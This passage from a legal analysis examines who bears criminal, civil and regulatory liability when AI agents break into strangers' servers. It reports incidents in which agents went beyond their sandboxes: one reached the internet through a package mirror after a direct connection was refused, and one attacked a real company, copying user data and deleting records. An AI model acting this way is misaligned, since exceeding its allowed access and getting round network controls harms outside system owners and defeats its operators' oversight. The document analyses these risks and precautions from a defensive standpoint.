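Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plausibly say it had not known what its agents could do. He thinks that after several incidents, another one would be at least "knowing".

This goes too far as a general rule. Every large operator has known since July that agents can attack strangers, but the Justice Department's policy concerns the facts that made a particular access unauthorised. An operator can know that agents sometimes break into systems without knowing that its own agent is entering a particular server. General warnings are better evidence of recklessness, but in these statutes recklessness applies only to the damage.

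A specific warning is much more dangerous for the operator. Suppose an alert at 14:00 shows that run 4821 is inside a stranger's database. The person on call for the operator identifies the owner at 14:10 but lets the run continue because its results are due that evening. From 14:10, that person knows the access is unauthorised and can stop it.

Under English law, a person who creates a danger and does nothing after noticing it can be guilty of a crime, even though the defence would say that they only failed to act. In *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who accidentally set a mattress alight, woke up, and moved to another room. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI agent, and a prosecutor would have to fit it to offences that require intent or knowledge. The case is still a good reason to pause a run immediately. If the person on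 call gives the agent new instructions or restarts it after a pause, the prosecution no longer has to rely on an omission.

An operator who turns off egress logging after a first incident, so that nobody can prove what the staff knew, could still be treated as knowing what its agent does. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court treated defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Merely failing to read the logs would not be enough, because the court distinguished wilful blindness from recklessness and negligence.

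### What prosecutors have done since July

By 13 October, nobody had brought criminal charges over the agents' break-ins, though the California attorney general had opened an inquiry (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*). The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that month that the bureau should go after people who create such models to commit crimes. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law.

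These statements make a case against a careless developer unlikely but don't rule one out. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that prosecutors could use existing statutes against a company that tests its agents recklessly and causes substantial damage. He said they might want to make an example of such a company, but he did not explain how they would prove intentional access.

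In Britain, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its incident. There is no public record of a police referral. In August, Martin asked Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic whether law enforcement had contacted them over possible computer misuse offences, and none of them replied. When UK prosecutors decide whether a case is in the public interest, the factors they weigh include the harm to victims, whether financial gain was the main purpose, and how sophisticated the efforts to hide the offender's identity were. An agent's use of Tor or invented identities might look like concealment, but it would be weak evidence about the operator unless someone there had arranged it.

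Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Bailey doubts that such an amendment would help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be neutral about technology. A lower standard for AI would also create an odd gap, because the operator of an ordinary program that broke into the same server would escape liability. Congress could instead create an offence of recklessly releasing any automated system that breaks into computers, which would cover an operator who foresees an attack and leaves the route open. It would be difficult to define recklessness so that it doesn't cover someone whose reasonable precautions failed.

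The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes the UK government's October plans to strengthen protection for essential services, improve the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and prepare a response to incidents involving agents. Such rules could require an operator to act without proof that it intended a crime.

### The proposed UK defence for researchers

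Security researchers in Britain have long complained that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 exposes them to prosecution for useful work. In December 2025, Security Minister Dan Jarvis said the government was looking at a legal defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. In February 2026, MPs debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill proposed two reviews of the law, then withdrew them after ministers gave assurances, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as CMA Amendments withdrawn at Committee Stage from CSR Bill*. In May, the government added reform of the Act to its planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

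The draft plans, as described in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, would provide a defence only for scanning internet-facing systems. The researcher would have to be a British national, hold an accreditation that about 300 people have (0.4% of the sector's workforce), and stop as soon as they found a vulnerability. Accredited researchers would also have to carry out tests personally, and the plans do not address AI agents. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

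On those terms, the defence would do little for operators of agents. An operator whose agent scans strangers' systems without being told to usually lacks the knowledge required for a section 1 offence, so needs no special defence. An operator who deliberately sends an agent to scan for weaknesses might need one, but would probably not qualify, because the defence requires them to do the work personally.

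Portugal's 2025 law is broader. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK '26* (2026), it protects good-faith security work even without explicit permission if the researcher acts only to find vulnerabilities, reports them immediately and avoids harmful actions such as installing malware. Once the owner fixes the problem, the researcher has ten days to delete any data obtained. An operator relying on a defence like this would have to build those conditions into the agent's tools and network rules, because an agent that found a flaw and then exploited it could lose the protection within seconds.

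## Who pays, and do egress controls count as reasonable care?

An operator that has committed no crime can still lose its server, be sued or have to answer to a regulator. The first consequence is usually an email from its hosting provider. Civil law can require a company to pay compensation for carelessness, even if nobody there wanted or expected a break-in.

### Complaints, suspension and bills

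Cloud providers make it easy for strangers to complain. Akamai's *Malicious Activity* page, which covers its Linode cloud service, has a reporting form that lists port scans alongside exploits. Akamai asks for logs with timestamps, the source address and the target, and warns that it may pass them on to the customer, so the operator may receive the details it needs to trace the run.

Providers' terms commonly prohibit scanning other people's systems without permission and allow the provider to suspend an account. The operator agreed to those terms, so its intentions hardly matter. A suspension can also shut down everything else on the account, including services unrelated to the agent.

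Some abuse complaints blame the wrong address, because a sender that needs no reply can forge the source address on the first packet of a handshake. *A plea to ignore abuse reports from "watchdogcyberdefense.com"* (Bourdon, 2024) describes a company that automatically complained to the owner of any address that seemed to have sent a first handshake packet to port 22. Most of the addresses appeared to be forged. Bourdon, whose own addresses drew complaints, had to explain this to hosting providers that threatened suspension.

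If the complainant's log shows a completed connection, the source address is almost certainly genuine. If it shows only a first packet, the address could be forged. The operator's egress log can then help establish whether the packet came from its network, provided the log covers every route out of the network. Without an egress log, the operator can't tell a false complaint from a true one. The provider may doubt the log if the operator could have edited it.

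A scan can also put the operator's address on a blocklist, which mail servers and firewalls use to refuse connections. If 40 containers share one address, a scan by one of them can get the other 39 blocked, along with the office's email if it leaves from the same address. Giving agents their own address limits the damage.

An agent can run up costs without harming anyone, as happened with the DN42 operator's cloud bill. Egress rules don't prevent this if the agent is allowed to use the cloud provider's interface to rent servers, so the account also needs a spending limit.

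### Civil claims under the US hacking statute

The CFAA also lets victims sue. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) says that a claimant under the Act's main access provision must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond it, and thereby obtained information. The claimant must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

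A victim of a real break-in can reach that threshold quickly, since 17 hours of an investigator's time at $300 an hour is enough to pass it. The statute counts the reasonable cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring data, plus revenue lost to service interruptions. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Van Buren* that the definitions of "damage" and "loss" focus on technological harms, such as corrupted files, so embarrassment or a competitor's use of copied data probably doesn't count.

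Intent is a much bigger obstacle. A civil claim requires a violation of the same provisions that prosecutors use, so the victim of an unprompted attack has the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. The statute also bars claims for negligent software design, which helps model developers. A victim has two years to sue from the act or the discovery of the damage.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

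The most important case so far on an agent's access to a website is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over its browser, Comet. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional AI assistant. When the user asks for a product on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's agents were not welcome, and Perplexity chose not to have the assistant identify itself to the site. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026.

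On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction. Smith reasoned that the CFAA concerns access by a person and that the assistant is a tool. The user accessed Amazon's computers with the tool's help, while Perplexity's servers never contacted them. The court did not decide whether a company could control an agent closely enough to gain access through it, and it did not address tort claims, civil claims for wrongs such as negligence.

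The ruling helps the operator of a coding agent less than it may seem to. The agent's commands run on the operator's machine and connect directly to the stranger's server, with no customer's browser in between. Ropes & Gray's law firm analysis *Tool or Intruder* (2026) warns that this design may lead to a different result. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), also a law firm analysis, advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. If an agent is only a tool, whoever runs it is most naturally the person who "accesses" a computer with it. The claimant would still have to prove that this person intended the access.

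Konnath's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and that it relies on contract law.

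Eslinger (2026), in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, reported that at a hearing on 20 November the judge suggested at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's employees, might be viable. On 1 December, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had since dismissed part of the complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed. The judge's decision does not settle whether Perplexity did anything wrong.

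Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling over its automated copying of public LinkedIn pages. A court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent injunction, as Ropes & Gray recount. An agent that opens an account or clicks through a website's terms could expose its operator to a similar claim, though a port scan usually involves no such agreement.

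### Trespass to chattels

The leading decision on whether unwanted traffic to a computer can be trespass to chattels (movable property) is the California Supreme Court's *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee sent six mass emails to as many as 35,000 company addresses. Intel's staff spent time trying to block them, but the computers kept working normally. The court rejected the claim because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired their functioning, and it did not accept lost staff time as a substitute for such harm.

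A scan that sends one packet to each of 9,000 servers would almost certainly fail the same test. The California Supreme Court contrasted Intel's case with an earlier one, *Thrifty-Tel v. Bezenek*, in which an automated search for authorisation codes overloaded a telephone company's system and left some subscribers without a line. An agent that guesses passwords at high speed could overload a system in a similar way, and one that deletes records has clearly caused harm.

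Before the Intel decision, some federal judges considered how much load a website would face if many others copied the defendant's robot. Courts may return to this argument now that so many people run agents. But trespass to chattels requires intentional interference, so the claim fits a scan the operator ordered much better than an attack nobody asked for.

### Negligence, and whether an agent is like an employee

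Negligence doesn't require intent. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss that the law compensates. In an analysis of a 2025 bill on AI, the California Legislature summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. That rule easily covers how an operator manages its sandbox and network.

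The type of loss may be a bigger obstacle to a negligence claim. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that businesses could not recover purely financial losses from a gas leak in negligence. A company that only paid for an investigation could lose for the same reason. A company has a better argument that it suffered property damage if an agent deleted its records, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

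Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work, even if they selected and supervised those employees carefully. If this rule covered AI agents, tested default-deny egress controls would not be a defence for the operator.

Traditionally, the rule that makes employers liable for their workers' wrongs doesn't apply to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program owes nobody a duty of care, so it commits no wrong for which an employer could be liable. But a company that gains from handing work to an agent arguably should also bear the cost of the agent's mistakes. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should hold AI programs to objective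 standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability, and that the people who design and use the programs are the ones really responsible.

The traditional view describes current law better. But the two views may differ less in practice than they seem to, since a court can demand a great deal of care from someone who runs an agent capable of hacking.

### The autonomy defence and EU product liability

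In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. This rule comes from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

The law probably changes less than its supporters might hope. An operator can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack. The claimant also still has to prove carelessness. Where several companies were involved, they can blame one another but not the model.

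The EU's revised *Product Liability Directive* goes further for some victims by making manufacturers pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. However, only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Someone might therefore have a claim if an agent destroyed their family photos, but a company that lost its production database would not.

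Liability falls mainly on the model's developer or the maker of the agent product. An operator that only uses the product is usually not a manufacturer, but it can become one by substantially modifying the product. A model still in internal testing may fall outside the directive. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective, so missing logs could make the manufacturer more likely to have to pay damages.

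### Do default-deny, expiry and logs show reasonable care?

American courts sometimes assess care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the expected harm it would prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden, P the probability of the harm and L its size. Suppose an operator's agents meet 1,000 blocked tasks a year and attack an outsider in one of every 1,000, the illustrative rate used earlier. If the average attack causes $50,000 of harm and default-deny prevents 90% of attacks, it prevents an average of $45,000 of harm a year. Reviewing 16 allowlist entries a week at five minutes each takes about 70 hours a year, or $7,000 at $100 an hour. The reviews alone would cost less than the harm prevented unless the average harm per attack fell below about $7,800. Set-up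 and lost work would add to the cost, but the precaution looks well worth taking.

The formula works best when applied to each precaution separately, because some are easier to justify than others. A refusal test takes an afternoon and can reveal an open connection before any run starts. Expiry dates also take little effort, but their benefit is less certain because none of the 2026 incidents is known to have come through an outdated entry. Decrypting all traffic takes much more work and adds little protection against a port scan.

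A court would also consider what other companies do, but following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not having working radios, although most of the industry had not adopted them. An operator therefore can't rely on many agent products coming with an open network. Claimants can quote the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October and the National Cyber Security Centre's advice in August, both of which recommend allowlists where possible.

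| Control | What it helps the operator show | How a claimant could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Default-deny egress | The operator recognised the risk and acted on it | A permitted service still led to the internet |
| Refusal test before each run | The rule worked that day | The test missed the route the agent used |
| Expiring entries | Access matched the task | The entry was too broad while it was valid |
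| Egress logs with alerts | The operator could detect and trace an attack | Staff saw the alert and let the run continue |

In July, OpenAI's outbound controls refused a direct connection, but agents had another route through the package mirror. Staff had traced a port-sweep alert to the evaluation two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. A jury would probably give more weight to the ignored alert than to the refused connection. Default-deny, expiry and logs are good evidence of care if the operator tests them and acts on what they reveal. An operator that ignores the alerts may be worse off in court than one that never had an alert, because the log proves what its staff knew.

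Operators still have good reason to keep logs. Without them, an operator can't refute a mistaken complaint, show that a scan stopped within seconds, or prove that another company's machine sent the traffic. Failing to monitor a dangerous agent is itself evidence of carelessness.

Under US federal court rules, a party should take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable, and it can face severe penalties for deliberately destroying them. When a credible complaint arrives, the operator should suspend automatic deletion for the run concerned and keep the allowlist version and the results of the refusal test. Since victims may have two years to bring a CFAA claim, keeping basic connection records for three years is safer than keeping them for one. Three years of records would take about 540 gigabytes at the earlier figure of a million connections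 a day.

Operators also needn't delay repairs for fear of seeming to admit fault. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use later safety improvements to prove earlier negligence.

### One break-in, three roles

Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a company whose domain matched a fictional target shows how a negligence claim might work. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson quote Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that a mainstream cybersecurity company could face lawsuits over similar mistakes. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, told them that the breaches by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models amounted to negligence. Courts often rely on experts like these to learn what a profession considers normal, though neither was giving a legal ruling.

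Anthropic developed the model and ran the agent, and Irregular supplied the environment, so the operator's role was split between them. The table assesses the claim as of April 2026, when the earliest incidents in Anthropic's July report took place.

| Element | Anthropic, running the agent | Anthropic, as developer | Irregular, as evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Likely, since it started an attack exercise | Less certain | Likely, since it built the environment |
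| Breach | Told the model it was offline without checking | Trained a model that treated reachable systems as permitted | Left the connection open and missed the real domain |
| Foreseeability | Fairly strong | Weaker | Strong |
| Causation | Strong | Arguable | Strong |

In April neither company could have read about a similar case, and Anthropic had not yet discovered its own incident from January. But both companies intended the test to run offline, and the obvious reason to isolate an agent told to hack, with no filters to stop it, is that it might hack the wrong target. Irregular's practice of checking invented names against real ones suggests that it had foreseen this particular mistake.

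If the same thing happened in December 2026, it would be hard to dispute that it was foreseeable, because the July disclosures described the danger and the companies involved have since published detailed explanations. The developer's position would also be weaker, because Anthropic's September assessment documents the faults in its models' reasoning. A developer that knows of such a fault and doesn't tell its customers could face a claim for failure to warn.

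Anthropic has made causation easier to prove by stating that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had had no internet access. The law accepts that one loss can have several causes, so pointing to the other's mistake may not clear either company. They could also argue that the victim was partly at fault, since Irregular says the victim's site lacked common protections. This argument has some force, but an owner's weak security doesn't entitle strangers to break in.

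The agent copied user data and deleted records. Suppose that investigating the break-in, restoring the records and informing users cost the victim $50,000, and that a jury assigned 50% of the fault to Irregular, 30% to Anthropic and 20% to the victim. The victim could recover $40,000. Because these are financial losses, in California it could collect the full $40,000 from either company, which could then seek a contribution from the other. Irregular would end up paying $25,000 and Anthropic $15,000.

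A small firm running a coding agent on its own server would probably bear most or all of the cost, because it controls the network. A developer that only supplied the model over the internet and couldn't see the firm's egress rules would have a much better defence than Anthropic has here.

It is unclear whether any victim plans to test these arguments in court. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Irregular did not answer when Martin asked in August whether affected organisations were considering legal action.

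### Contracts and insurance

Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss. An evaluation contract can make one company responsible for checking that the environment is isolated, and can require it to compensate the other for claims by outsiders. Outsiders aren't bound by the contract and can still sue either company.

Liability caps limit how much of the loss a contract shifts. If an evaluator's liability is capped at a year's fees of $100,000 and an incident costs its client $1 million, the client bears the other $900,000. Standard terms for AI services also tend to make the customer responsible for how it uses the model. An operator should read them before assuming the developer will pay.

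Cyber insurance may cover claims by outsiders harmed through the operator's network, but some policies may cover only attacks by intruders, not damage by the operator's own software. General liability policies are becoming less dependable for these claims because, since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude harm from generative AI.

An operator that declares default-deny egress on its insurance application, but has only a label and no working rule, could lose its cover when it needs it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy, alleging that the customer had misdescribed its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Refusal test results would help to show that the operator's declaration was true.

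### Regulators and reporting duties

Regulators can act before a victim sues. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported in October that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so a company that advertises an isolated environment could face action over that description as well as over the break-in.

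The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. It can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests in which agents escaped, so the Commission may first have to establish that the law applies.

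Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Public Citizen and other nonprofits have filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against five companies, including Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's unfair competition law. The case is about the developers' overall conduct, so even a victory would not necessarily settle what an ordinary operator owes the owner of a hacked server.

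State reporting laws mostly cover large developers too. California already requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. California's definition of a critical incident mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a break-in that deleted a few hundred records might not qualify.

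A small operator is therefore unlikely to have a duty to report under these AI laws. Data breach laws may require the hacked company to inform people whose personal data the agent copied, but the company can't do so if it hasn't noticed the break-in. The operator may be the only one who knows, so it should tell the company at once. The longer it waits, the more damage the stolen credentials can cause, and the operator may have to pay for that damage.
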